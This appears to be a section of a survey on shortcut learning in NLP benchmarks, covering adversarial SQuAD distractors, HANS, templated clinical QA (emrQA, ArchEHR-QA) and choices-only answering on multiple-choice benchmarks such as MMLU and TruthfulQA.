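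Several details suggest that word matching caused the errors. In the four systems Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. Systems were more likely to stay correct when the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question. For one system, the paragraph and question shared four consecutive words in 41.5% of the items it still got right, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Systems also stayed correct more often on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves few others to match.

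A second method, AddAny, added ten words chosen by trial and error, without regard to grammar. The four systems' average F1 fell from about 76 to 6.7 when these could include words from the question, and to 46.1 when they were limited to common English words. Question words therefore caused much of the drop, although meaningless text lowered scores even without them.

Retraining on such examples raised one system's score on AddSent items from 34.8 to 70.4, but apparently by teaching it to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2. Later researchers varied the added sentences more to keep systems from learning such patterns, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019). SQuAD 2.0 added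 questions that the passage doesn't answer.

### HANS: inference items that break the overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a similar test for inference, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three rules that a model might follow instead of working out what the sentences mean. For each rule, the table gives an item on which it fails and BERT's accuracy on all such items.

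| Rule | What it treats as entailed | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

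Each rule is a special case of the one above it. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. A model that follows the rules gets every entailed item right and every other item wrong. Guessing would get about half of each right, so scores near zero on the non-entailed items are evidence that a model is following a rule.

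The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

All four models were trained on MultiNLI. BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set, and the other three scored 67% to 77%. On HANS, all four got at least 93% of the entailed items right for every rule. On the non-entailed items, the three older models scored between 1% and 11%. BERT did somewhat better, but it failed every item that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

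HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items (75% and 77%), so they were probably not following the overlap rule.

### How training data teaches the rule

A model learns the overlap rule because the rule is usually right in training. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 items in MultiNLI's training set that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so following it gives the right answer on 89% of these items. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning that a missing negation means contradiction, while keeping the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves only 128 of the 392,702 training items to correct the rule.

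According to Gururangan and colleagues, roughly 96% of the SNLI hypotheses that use only the premise's words are entailments. This imbalance arises because writers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, and they usually added new words when the hypothesis had to be neutral or false but didn't need to when it had to be true. They could have written false hypotheses by rearranging the premise's words, such as by changing "The doctor paid the actor" to "The actor paid the doctor", but they seldom did.

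Word overlap is also a cue in recent datasets written by language models. Chomphooyod and colleagues tested their inference items about Southeast Asia with a rule based only on the share of words the two sentences have in common. The rule predicts entailment when overlap is high, contradiction when it is medium, and neutral when it is low. Its weighted F1 was 57% before filtering and 40% on the final hard set, where guessing would give about 33%.

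To find out whether the data or the models caused the failure, McCoy and colleagues retrained the same four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new items built from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS, with no loss on MultiNLI. Only the model that ignores word order still did badly on the lexical overlap items, which can't be solved without word order. The original failure was therefore mostly due to the training data.

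The extra training helped less broadly than these scores suggest. In one run, the extra training data included non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones, and BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed". On word-overlap items from a different source, which used comparisons such as "more nasty than", the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

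In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained on MultiNLI in the ordinary way still scored about 10% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. Training it to rely less on automatically detected shortcuts raised the average to 54%, but results varied widely between runs.

### Current models

Current language models, including fairly small ones, mostly no longer show the failure that HANS exposed. Irrelevant text can still mislead them, and some find information in long documents much less reliably when the question doesn't share words with the relevant passage.

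The change on HANS had already begun with the models of 2023. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested general models without training them on inference data. The table shows their accuracy on non-entailed items.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 98% | 49% | 47% |
| Llama 2 70B | 41% | 54% | 35% |
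| Llama 2 13B | 42% | 6% | 1% |

GPT-4 handled the doctor and actor example correctly but still missed about a quarter of the subsequence items. Gemini-Pro labelled "The professor recommended the bankers" as following from a premise in which the manager near the professor recommended them. Its explanation was that the hypothesis restated the premise. When the prompt included three solved MultiNLI items, Llama 2 70B labelled almost every item as entailed and scored below 4% on each of the three types.

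In November 2026, Delaunay tested small open models on 300 HANS items in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* Seven were "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The two with fewer than a billion parameters got only 16% and 21% of the non-entailed constituent items right. The five with 3 to 27 billion parameters got 73% to 95% of these right, and 89% to 94% of all items. Some of these five still leaned towards entailment. The largest, for example, got every entailed item right but only 85% of the non-entailed ones.

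Reasoning in writing before answering also helped. Gemma 4 8B, a small general model, got all 86 non-entailed constituent items right this way. Qwen3.5-4B got 99.5% of the HANS items right when it finished reasoning within its length limit, but it often ran out of space, and the items it finished may have been easier. When Gemma 4 had to give its answer as structured data, it often labeled entailed items as non-entailed. It got 99% of the non-entailed items right but only 43% of the entailed ones, so a low HANS score no longer necessarily means that a model is using the overlap rule.

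These samples are small, and some models may have seen HANS's templates in training, because it has been public since 2019. Still, the best current models are far ahead of models this size and presumably do at least as well.

Distracting text is a more persistent problem. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding related but irrelevant context made models fail on questions they could otherwise answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that controlled distractors in mathematics problems affected both the models' choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic. Training with strong distractors helped even on problems unlike those in training, a better result than Jia and Liang got from retraining. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors in the context still easily mislead models.

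*Sieve and Sage* (2026) tested a language model on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and gave it retrieved documents to help it answer. Changing one document so that it conflicted with the others cut accuracy from 35% to 23%, and an adversarial document cut it to 25%. The model was weak to begin with, so these results are little evidence about the best models. A conflicting document is also a different test from Jia and Liang's, because it offers evidence for a wrong answer and doesn't just repeat the question's words. Irrelevant text can mislead a model for reasons other than shared words, so these results don't show that models still rely on the old matching rule.

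*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of shared words more directly. The benchmark hides a relevant sentence in a long text and asks about it in different words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but at 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Long-document tests whose questions repeat the answer sentence's words can therefore overstate how well a model finds information.

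Frontier models also rely on familiar words even when the question and passage don't overlap. When *Caliper* (2026) replaced the familiar nouns in two reasoning benchmarks, the average accuracy of nine frontier models fell by 30 points on one and 18 on the other. Part of that drop may not reflect a shortcut, since a model can need what it knows about a familiar noun to answer the question.

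## Clinical questions generated from templates

In many question sets about hospital records, the question and the record share words because software built the question from the record. Researchers generate questions this way mainly because writing them by hand is expensive. Crowd workers can write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, but writing useful questions about a patient's treatment and marking the answers takes medical training, and privacy rules limit who may see the notes. *emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) therefore reused expert annotations from i2b2, a series of public challenges in extracting information from clinical text. Experts had marked drugs, doses, diagnoses and tests in anonymised patient notes, and the emrQA pipeline turns these annotations into more than 400,000 question-answer pairs.

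### From annotation to question

The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Collecting questions.** Physicians at the US Veterans Administration supplied 976 questions that they often want a record to answer. Pampari and colleagues added 5,696 questions that medical experts had written about 71 patient records, and 15 from an older study of physicians.
2. **Making templates.** Software replaced the medical terms with slots, and experts corrected the results. This left 680 templates, such as "Has this patient ever been on |medication|?"
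3. **Filling the slots.** Software inserts the terms that the i2b2 experts marked. If they marked Flagyl, an antibiotic, in a patient's note, the template becomes "Has this patient ever been on Flagyl?"
4. **Taking the answer.** Software copies the whole line of the note that contains the annotation. Pampari and colleagues chose lines over single words because physicians need the context.

The same annotation fills the slot in the question and determines which line is the answer, so "Flagyl" usually appears in both the question and the answer line. A model can find the line by looking for the name, without knowing that Flagyl is a drug. The same word-matching shortcut works on SQuAD.

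Because the slot terms come from the patient's own notes, emrQA also has no questions about drugs that the notes don't mention. A model trained on it therefore gets no practice in recognising that a record has no answer. Pampari and colleagues suggested extending the method to address both problems, by filling slots with a synonym of the marked term or with a term unrelated to the note.

The templates also vary less than their number suggests. A physician gave each one a logical form, a formal statement of what the question asks for, and the 680 templates share only 94 forms. Templates with the same form count as paraphrases, for example "How was the |problem| managed?" and "What was done to correct the patient's |problem|?" Pampari and colleagues measured the overlap between paraphrases with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct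 words in the pair. The average was 0.72, which means that nearly three quarters of the words in a typical pair are the same, though they took it as a sign of varied wording.

### Many questions from few patterns

In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) examined the two largest parts of emrQA, Medication and Relation. Medication questions are about drugs and doses, and Relation questions are about how problems, tests and treatments are connected. The paper's main reading model was DocReader (2017). Scores are in F1, as on SQuAD.

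| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 222,957 | 904,592 |
| Patient notes | 261 | 423 |
| Templates | 80 | 139 |
| Answers containing the question's key phrase (50 sampled) | 96% | 100% |
| Share of training questions that worked about as well as all of them | 20% | 5% |
| F1 of medical experts' answers against emrQA's (50 sampled) | 74.7 | 95.4 |
| F1 of DocReader on the test set | 70.5 | 94.9 |

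Relation has more than 2,100 questions per note on average, although the average note has about 890 words, so it is not surprising that most of the questions were redundant for training. In both parts, the reduced training set contained about 31,000 questions. Yue and colleagues drew them from every training note, so the result shows that more questions about the same notes add little, but not that a model could learn as much from fewer notes.

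Flawed reference answers limit what the scores can show, especially for Medication. For the Flagyl question, the right answer is "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl". The emrQA answer leaves out the first four words and includes part of the next sentence, about the patient having no fever at discharge. This happens because the pipeline copies lines from the source notes, many of which break sentences across lines. Two experts rated the sampled answers out of 5, giving averages of 3.92 for Medication and 4.75 for Relation. DocReader's scores were close to those of the experts on both parts, so a better model would have had little room to score higher. Three versions of BERT, two of them trained on biomedical or clinical text, scored slightly below DocReader.

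Yue and colleagues also examined 50 of DocReader's wrong answers from each part. They attributed 90% of these errors to the dataset, mostly because the model had found the key information but chosen different start or end points from the reference answer. Only 2% might have come from missing medical knowledge. Pampari and colleagues had judged that 39% of a sample of 105 questions needed medical or other world knowledge. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of questions. A model may answer a question by matching a word even when a person reading the note properly would need medical knowledge to answer it.

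To compare easy and hard questions, Yue and colleagues tested a simpler model on each template and called the template easy if the model's score was above the overall average. By this measure, 91% of Relation questions and 73% of Medication questions were easy. The labels are relative, however, and DocReader's F1 on the "hard" Relation questions was almost 90.

### Flagyl and metronidazole

Metronidazole is the generic name of Flagyl, so if a physician asks whether the patient has ever been on metronidazole, the note still contains the answer, but searching for that word no longer finds it. Answering other questions takes more than recognizing a synonym. A physician may ask about a history of mental illness when the note mentions only depression, or ask why a patient takes a blood-pressure drug when the note names the drug and the condition in different places. Yue and colleagues argue that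 such cases are common in practice and that emrQA's method largely leaves them out.

To test the synonym case on a large scale, Yue and colleagues used software to replace medical terms in Relation's test questions with synonyms from the UMLS, a database of medical terms. This produced 125,338 altered questions. They left the training questions unchanged. They then compared the ordinary DocReader with a version that also received information from the UMLS about the concept behind each medical term. The extra information raised F1 on the altered questions by about 5 points.

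Medical knowledge therefore helps when the question and note use different names for the same thing. The benefit is probably larger than measured, because the method of adding knowledge was basic and software chose the synonyms, some of which may not have fitted. The result is also dated, because current general models can already identify Flagyl as metronidazole. The original emrQA questions are still a poor test of such knowledge, because they hardly ever require it.

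### New questions about unfamiliar notes

emrQA's usual test pairs new notes with templates the model saw in training. Yue and colleagues used 50 new questions to test models trained on Relation. Medical experts wrote the questions about notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records that emrQA does not use. Twelve questions filled old templates with terms absent from the training data, such as "How was the diagnosis of acute cholecystitis made?" Another 21 reworded existing questions, and 17 asked for information that no emrQA question covers, such as which chemotherapy drugs the patient is receiving.

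| Questions | Number | DocReader, exact answers | DocReader, F1 | ClinicalBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation test set | 181,464 | 87% | 94.9 | 93.1 |
| Old templates, new notes | 12 | 7 of 12 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Reworded questions, new notes | 21 | 8 of 21 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| New kinds of question, new notes | 17 | 5 of 17 | 35.4 | 48.8 |

DocReader lost 23 points on questions that kept the templates' wording. That loss must come from the unfamiliar notes and terms, or from differences in how the experts marked the answers. It lost another 14 points on reworded questions and a further 22 on new kinds of question. These later losses are better evidence that the model had learned emrQA's templates, because all three groups of questions use the same kind of notes. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on MIMIC-III text, lost 11 points on the reworded questions and a further 13 on the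 new kinds.

With groups this small, one question can move a score by several points, and some of the differences may be due to chance. The new kinds of question may also be harder. Noise in the reference answers probably matters less here than it would for Medication, since the experts' answers to the sampled Relation questions almost always agreed with emrQA's. The overall drop is too large for any of these problems to explain away, but how much of it is due to the templates is uncertain.

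### Template datasets after emrQA

In *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2024) reviewed 47 papers published up to September 2023 and found that all the large datasets used templates. emrQA was by far the most popular, though they considered its questions repetitive and not very realistic. A later dataset, emrKBQA, applied emrQA's templates to database tables and produced 940,000 items. Datasets with questions written by people were much smaller. Physicians wrote RadQA's 6,148 questions about radiology reports, and medical experts wrote DiSCQ's 2,029 about discharge summaries.

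The review also reports that, in a sample of 100 questions people had written about MIMIC-III discharge summaries for a later dataset, 54 fitted emrQA's templates. The templates began as physicians' questions, so they cover much of what people ask, but a benchmark made only from them would miss questions like the other 46.

In *ECG-QA*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) took more care over wording. Their dataset has 70 templates for questions about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used ChatGPT to draft paraphrases of each template, selected and edited these by hand, and kept the wordings in the test set out of the training data. The answer has to come from a recording, so there is no passage to match against the question's words.

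Oh and colleagues also trained a model on the questions alone. On yes/no questions about a single ECG, it got 67.7% right, the same as always giving the most frequent answer, while the best model that also saw the ECG got 74.6%. On questions that offered two options, the question-only model got 31.0% right, compared with 57.1% for the best model that also saw the ECG. The questions did contain some cues, because the question-only model had an AUC of 0.63 on the yes/no questions, somewhat better than guessing. One possible reason is that some heart conditions named in the questions are present more often than others.

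These results suggest that templates need not give away the answer. Oh and colleagues did not compare familiar with unfamiliar wordings, so the results don't show how much the paraphrases helped. The researchers think medical practitioners would have written more varied paraphrases than ChatGPT did.

### Questions that patients asked

ArchEHR-QA starts with questions from patients. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, took posts from a public health forum in which people asked about a hospital stay. The posters' own records were not available, so the researchers looked for other patients' discharge summaries that could answer the same questions. A search program retrieved ten candidate summaries per post. The researchers chose suitable ones by hand and made small changes to the post so its details matched the record, without changing what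 the person wanted to know.

For each of the 134 cases, the two researchers and a clinician also wrote a short version of the question, as a clinician would understand it. These versions average about 10 words, compared with 91 for the posts. Annotators marked each sentence of the note excerpt as essential, supplementary or not relevant, and clinicians wrote an answer of about 75 words.

This process doesn't require the question and the answer to share a drug's name. Patients often use different words from their doctors, such as "pelvic" where a note has "inferior perineal". Some overlap may remain because the search program ranked summaries by the words they shared with the post, though the researchers reduced this effect by adding standard diagnosis names to both texts before the search.

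This care keeps the dataset small, at 134 cases compared with emrQA's hundreds of thousands of pairs. The 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition used 167 cases, 20 for development and the rest for testing.

### Copying the style of the reference questions

In one part of the competition, systems had to turn a patient's post into a clinician's question of at most 15 words. The score is the average of four measures that compare the result with the reference question. ROUGE-Lsum counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare words in context. AlignScore estimates whether the two texts agree in content, and MEDCON compares the medical concepts they mention.

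Because the score depends on one reference text, a system can gain by imitating how its writers phrase questions. Several entrants did this openly:

- Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of "High-Scoring Patterns", including "Why was [X] recommended to him/her?" They then tuned the prompt automatically, with 15% of the tuning goal assigned to the structure of the question.
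- Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had two models write several candidates. Their software chose the one most similar in type and wording to the reference questions of the development cases.
- Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three example questions and told it to act as a clinical administrative assistant.

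For comparison, Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, ran a smaller model on a desktop computer with plain rewriting rules and five examples. They did not score candidates against patterns. The table shows their entry and the five leading ones on the 47 test cases.

| Entry | ROUGE-Lsum | BERTScore | AlignScore | MEDCON | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosen and colleagues | 35.3 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 31.2 |
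| KPSCMI team | 27.8 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
| OptiMed team | 28.8 | 43.1 | 27.7 | 19.9 | 29.9 |
| Majeedi and colleagues | 31.3 | 43.6 | 15.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Irankhah and Fodeh | 28.2 | 40.6 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| Yurt and colleagues | 22.9 | 36.9 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 25.6 |

The ranking depends heavily on wording. The winning entry had the lowest MEDCON score of the six and won because of its lead on ROUGE-Lsum and BERTScore. It would have finished behind KPSCMI and OptiMed on the average of AlignScore and MEDCON alone. Yurt and colleagues also scored higher than Irankhah and Fodeh on both AlignScore and MEDCON, but lower overall.

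A fluent question can omit details a clinician would want. In an example from Hosen and colleagues, a patient described pain and listed the drugs trihexyphenidyl, thorazine and cocaine. The reference question kept the drugs, but their system produced "What are the potential causes of the patient's persistent chest pain?" However, examples in the prompt can also teach a model what to include. On the development cases, a prompt with three examples raised ROUGE-Lsum from 18.8 to 32.6 and MEDCON from 9.2 to 17.2, compared with a plain prompt.

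The clearest sign of overfitting comes from Irankhah and Fodeh. On the development cases, their two models scored 26.1 without pattern scoring and 33.1 with it. The better version also used the patient's note, but another version with the note and step-by-step reasoning, and no pattern scoring, got only 24.0. The patterns therefore probably account for most of the gain. They came from the same 20 cases that produced the development score, and the gain did not carry over to the test:

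| ROUGE-Lsum | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Irankhah and Fodeh, without pattern scoring | 33.1 | not submitted |
| Irankhah and Fodeh, with pattern scoring | 44.6 | 28.2 |
| Yurt and colleagues | 23.5 | 22.9 |

Part of the drop may be because the competition did not supply notes for this part of the test. Even so, a system that had closely matched the phrasing of 20 reference questions did much worse on 47 new ones, while the performance of a system with plain rules barely changed.

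Another part of the competition avoids the problem by having systems identify which sentences of the note are needed to answer the question. Phrasing can't raise the score on this task, but the score needs its own baseline. Yurt and colleagues found that marking every sentence as relevant gives an F1 of 44 on the development cases, and the winning system, from Majeedi and colleagues, reached 63.7 on the test. The task also gives some idea of how far models have moved beyond word matching. On the development cases, the system of Hosen and colleagues had an F1 of 60.2 when it searched with the patient's own post and 62.9 when it searched with a short clinical question, so everyday language lowered its score only slightly.

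## Answer options that can be picked without the question

The right answer to a multiple-choice item is always among the options, so a model may be able to find it by comparing them, without using the question. Writers word true answers differently from false but believable ones, as with SNLI's hypotheses.

### How wrong options give themselves away

Here is an invented item with its question removed:

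- A. It freezes solid.
- B. It usually stays liquid near the bottom, because water is densest at about 4 °C.
- C. It turns completely to ice.
- D. It always evaporates.

Without seeing the question, the best guess among options A to D is B. A and C mean the same thing, so if only one option is right, it can't be either of them. D contains "always", so a single exception would make it false. B is the longest option, contains a hedge ("usually") and gives a reason, as writers often do when an answer has to be strictly correct. B is the right answer to the question, which was "What happens to the water in a deep lake during a cold winter?"

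Someone who knows some physics could also pick B without seeing the question. They could guess from the options that it is about a lake in winter, and they would know that water at 4 °C sinks below colder water. This uses the knowledge that the item is meant to test, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as a shortcut.

Some cues depend on how the writer produced the wrong options. If the wrong options are all versions of one mistake, the right option is the odd one out. If the writer made them by changing details of the right option, the right option is the most typical of the set. For example, among "4 °C at the bottom", "4 °C at the surface", "0 °C at the bottom" and "10 °C in the middle", the first shares a detail with two others, and no other option shares a detail with more than one. These two cues favor opposite choices, so a model has to use the one that suits the particular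 benchmark. The negation cue also varies by benchmark, marking false sentences in SNLI but true ones in TruthfulQA.

### Language models without the question

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested four open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, showing them the four answer options for each item but not the question. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, mostly from exams) and HellaSwag. The prompts contained 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat the majority-class baseline. Llama 2 70B did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

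The researchers then tested three explanations, the first being that the models had memorised the answer key. They showed the models each question with the right answer repeated as all four options, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well on these tests, and the models beat the baseline just once, by a small margin. This rules out little beyond exact memorisation, since a model that had seen the options in another order would also fail.

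The second explanation was that an option can look right or wrong by itself. To test this, the researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false, then converted the judgements into a score comparable with four-way accuracy. If a model accepted *k* options including the right one, it scored 1/*k*, its chance of picking the right one at random from those it accepted. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, this score was lower than the models' accuracy when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested this way did better with one option at a time. This fits the difference in style between HellaSwag's right endings, which people wrote, and its wrong endings, which a model wrote.

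The third explanation was that the models inferred the missing question from the options. When asked to write a question for the options and then answer it, they did about as well on ARC and MMLU as with the options alone. Giving them a random question from the test set instead lowered their scores in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers read 50 of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of these, one of the options answered the question the model had written, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

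Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with twelve newer models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning in writing, with no solved examples. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The table gives choices-only accuracy for six of the models; guessing would score 25%.

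| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

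Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, so it helped less often than it did with the full item. Longer reasoning added little more. Including "I don't know" as a fifth option changed most scores by only a few points.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better when they also saw the question, so they weren't relying on the options alone. SuperGPQA is more concerning because, without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only slightly higher with the questions than without them, though reasoning widened the gap.

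### A model trained on the options

Training on a benchmark's options lets a model learn the cues they contain. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained on each benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise they trained on half of the test set and scored the model on the other half.

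Raw scores are hard to compare because the benchmarks have different numbers of answer options. The last column therefore shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score the model closed, calculated as (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
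| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro's questions come with pictures, and the model saw neither the pictures nor the questions.

Without the question, untrained models did worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, than on the full HellaSwag, but the trained model did better on GoldenSwag. A low choices-only score from an untrained model therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is free of cues.

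MMLU-Pro, also meant as an improvement, used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options for MMLU, raising the number of options from four to ten. This lowered the score from guessing by 15 points, but the trained model's score rose slightly. The new options apparently added cues, much as GPT-4's inference hypotheses contained more cues than those written by SNLI's workers. Chandak and colleagues found a similar result with YourBench, which has a language model write both the questions and the options from documents. The trained model scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU.

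Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the questions. A general-purpose model may therefore use much less of the information in the options than the trained one. Chandak and colleagues note that it may not use these cues when it is given the question.

### Is guessing the question a shortcut?

Chandak and colleagues argue that any score above chance from the answer options alone casts doubt on a benchmark, because the model hasn't seen the question. Balepur and colleagues disagree. They argue that a model may recall facts, rule out false statements or infer the missing question, much as students who half know a subject do when they guess, and that all of these take skills the items are supposed to test.

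To see which methods models use, they read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B wrote before choosing an option. One researcher sorted 180 of these texts from ARC by strategy, about equally divided between right and wrong answers. A second researcher labelled 20 of them independently and agreed in 93% of cases. They found five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
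| Recalling a fact | Living things need energy to survive, so that option is true |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders don't eat grass |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the four options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

They consider only the last of these a clear problem. On ARC, shallow cues were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers, but on MMLU no strategy predicted success or failure. When the models guessed a question and picked the right option, their question matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When they picked a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

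This gap is less informative than it looks, because a model that guesses the right question about school science will usually answer it correctly. Guessed questions that match the original are therefore bound to be more common among right answers. The models may also have seen some of the items in training, although no guessed question was identical to the original.

The method also assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model chose, which is hard to prove. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models mostly kept the same answer with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 correctly identified a model's chosen option from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. In the third check, they altered 42 items, for example by duplicating the right option or replacing it with "banana", and each time the model either changed its answer or mentioned the oddity. They treat the reasoning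 as soft evidence, which seems right, since a model could pass all three checks and still not mention a subtle cue it used, such as an option's length.

Two of their examples show how hard it can be to tell real knowledge from a shortcut. Given only "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", a model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. It used real knowledge, but it found the answer by looking for the odd one out. Another question asked which of four items would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which was the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

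*BenchMarker*, the 2026 audit by Balepur and colleagues, measures this distinction. Three models each pick an option without seeing the question and then guess the question. The audit counts a shortcut only if the majority picks the right option and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. GPT-5 compared the questions and agreed with human labels 82% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the models got 83% of the items right without the question, but only 6% counted as shortcuts, compared with 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag.

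Ten models given the full items were, on average, no more accurate on items with shortcuts than on the rest, and removing the items with shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking. This suggests that these shortcuts have little effect on comparisons between leading general models, but it doesn't show the same for a model trained on the benchmark.

The two sides disagree partly because they assume different purposes for the test items. If an item is meant to test whether a model can use the question, any success without the question is a failure of the item. If it is meant to test knowledge, a model that infers the missing question from the options and answers it has shown that knowledge, and the score is misleading only when the model relies on shallow cues.

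### TruthfulQA: two attempts at a fair format

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has been at the centre of this dispute. It contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people get wrong because of a false belief. One is about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach.

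The benchmark originally had models answer in their own words, so it listed several versions of the same true or false answer to help graders recognise it. The multiple-choice version reused this list, pairing one right answer with four or five wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. This mattered less at first, because researchers had a model rate the probability of each answer separately. Later it became common to show a model all the options at once, which let it compare them.

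Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how much the options revealed. They used two rules:

1. Discard any option that would make another option true as well. In an item about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option says it is about smoking weed and another that it is about smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, so both are wrong.
2. Choose the odd one out.

On the 256 questions they examined, random guessing would score about 22%, and the second rule alone scored 73%. A model that applied the combined rules perfectly would score 79.6%. When they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules without seeing the questions, it scored about 67%. The hand labelling behind the 79.6% contained an error, so that figure may be slightly too high.

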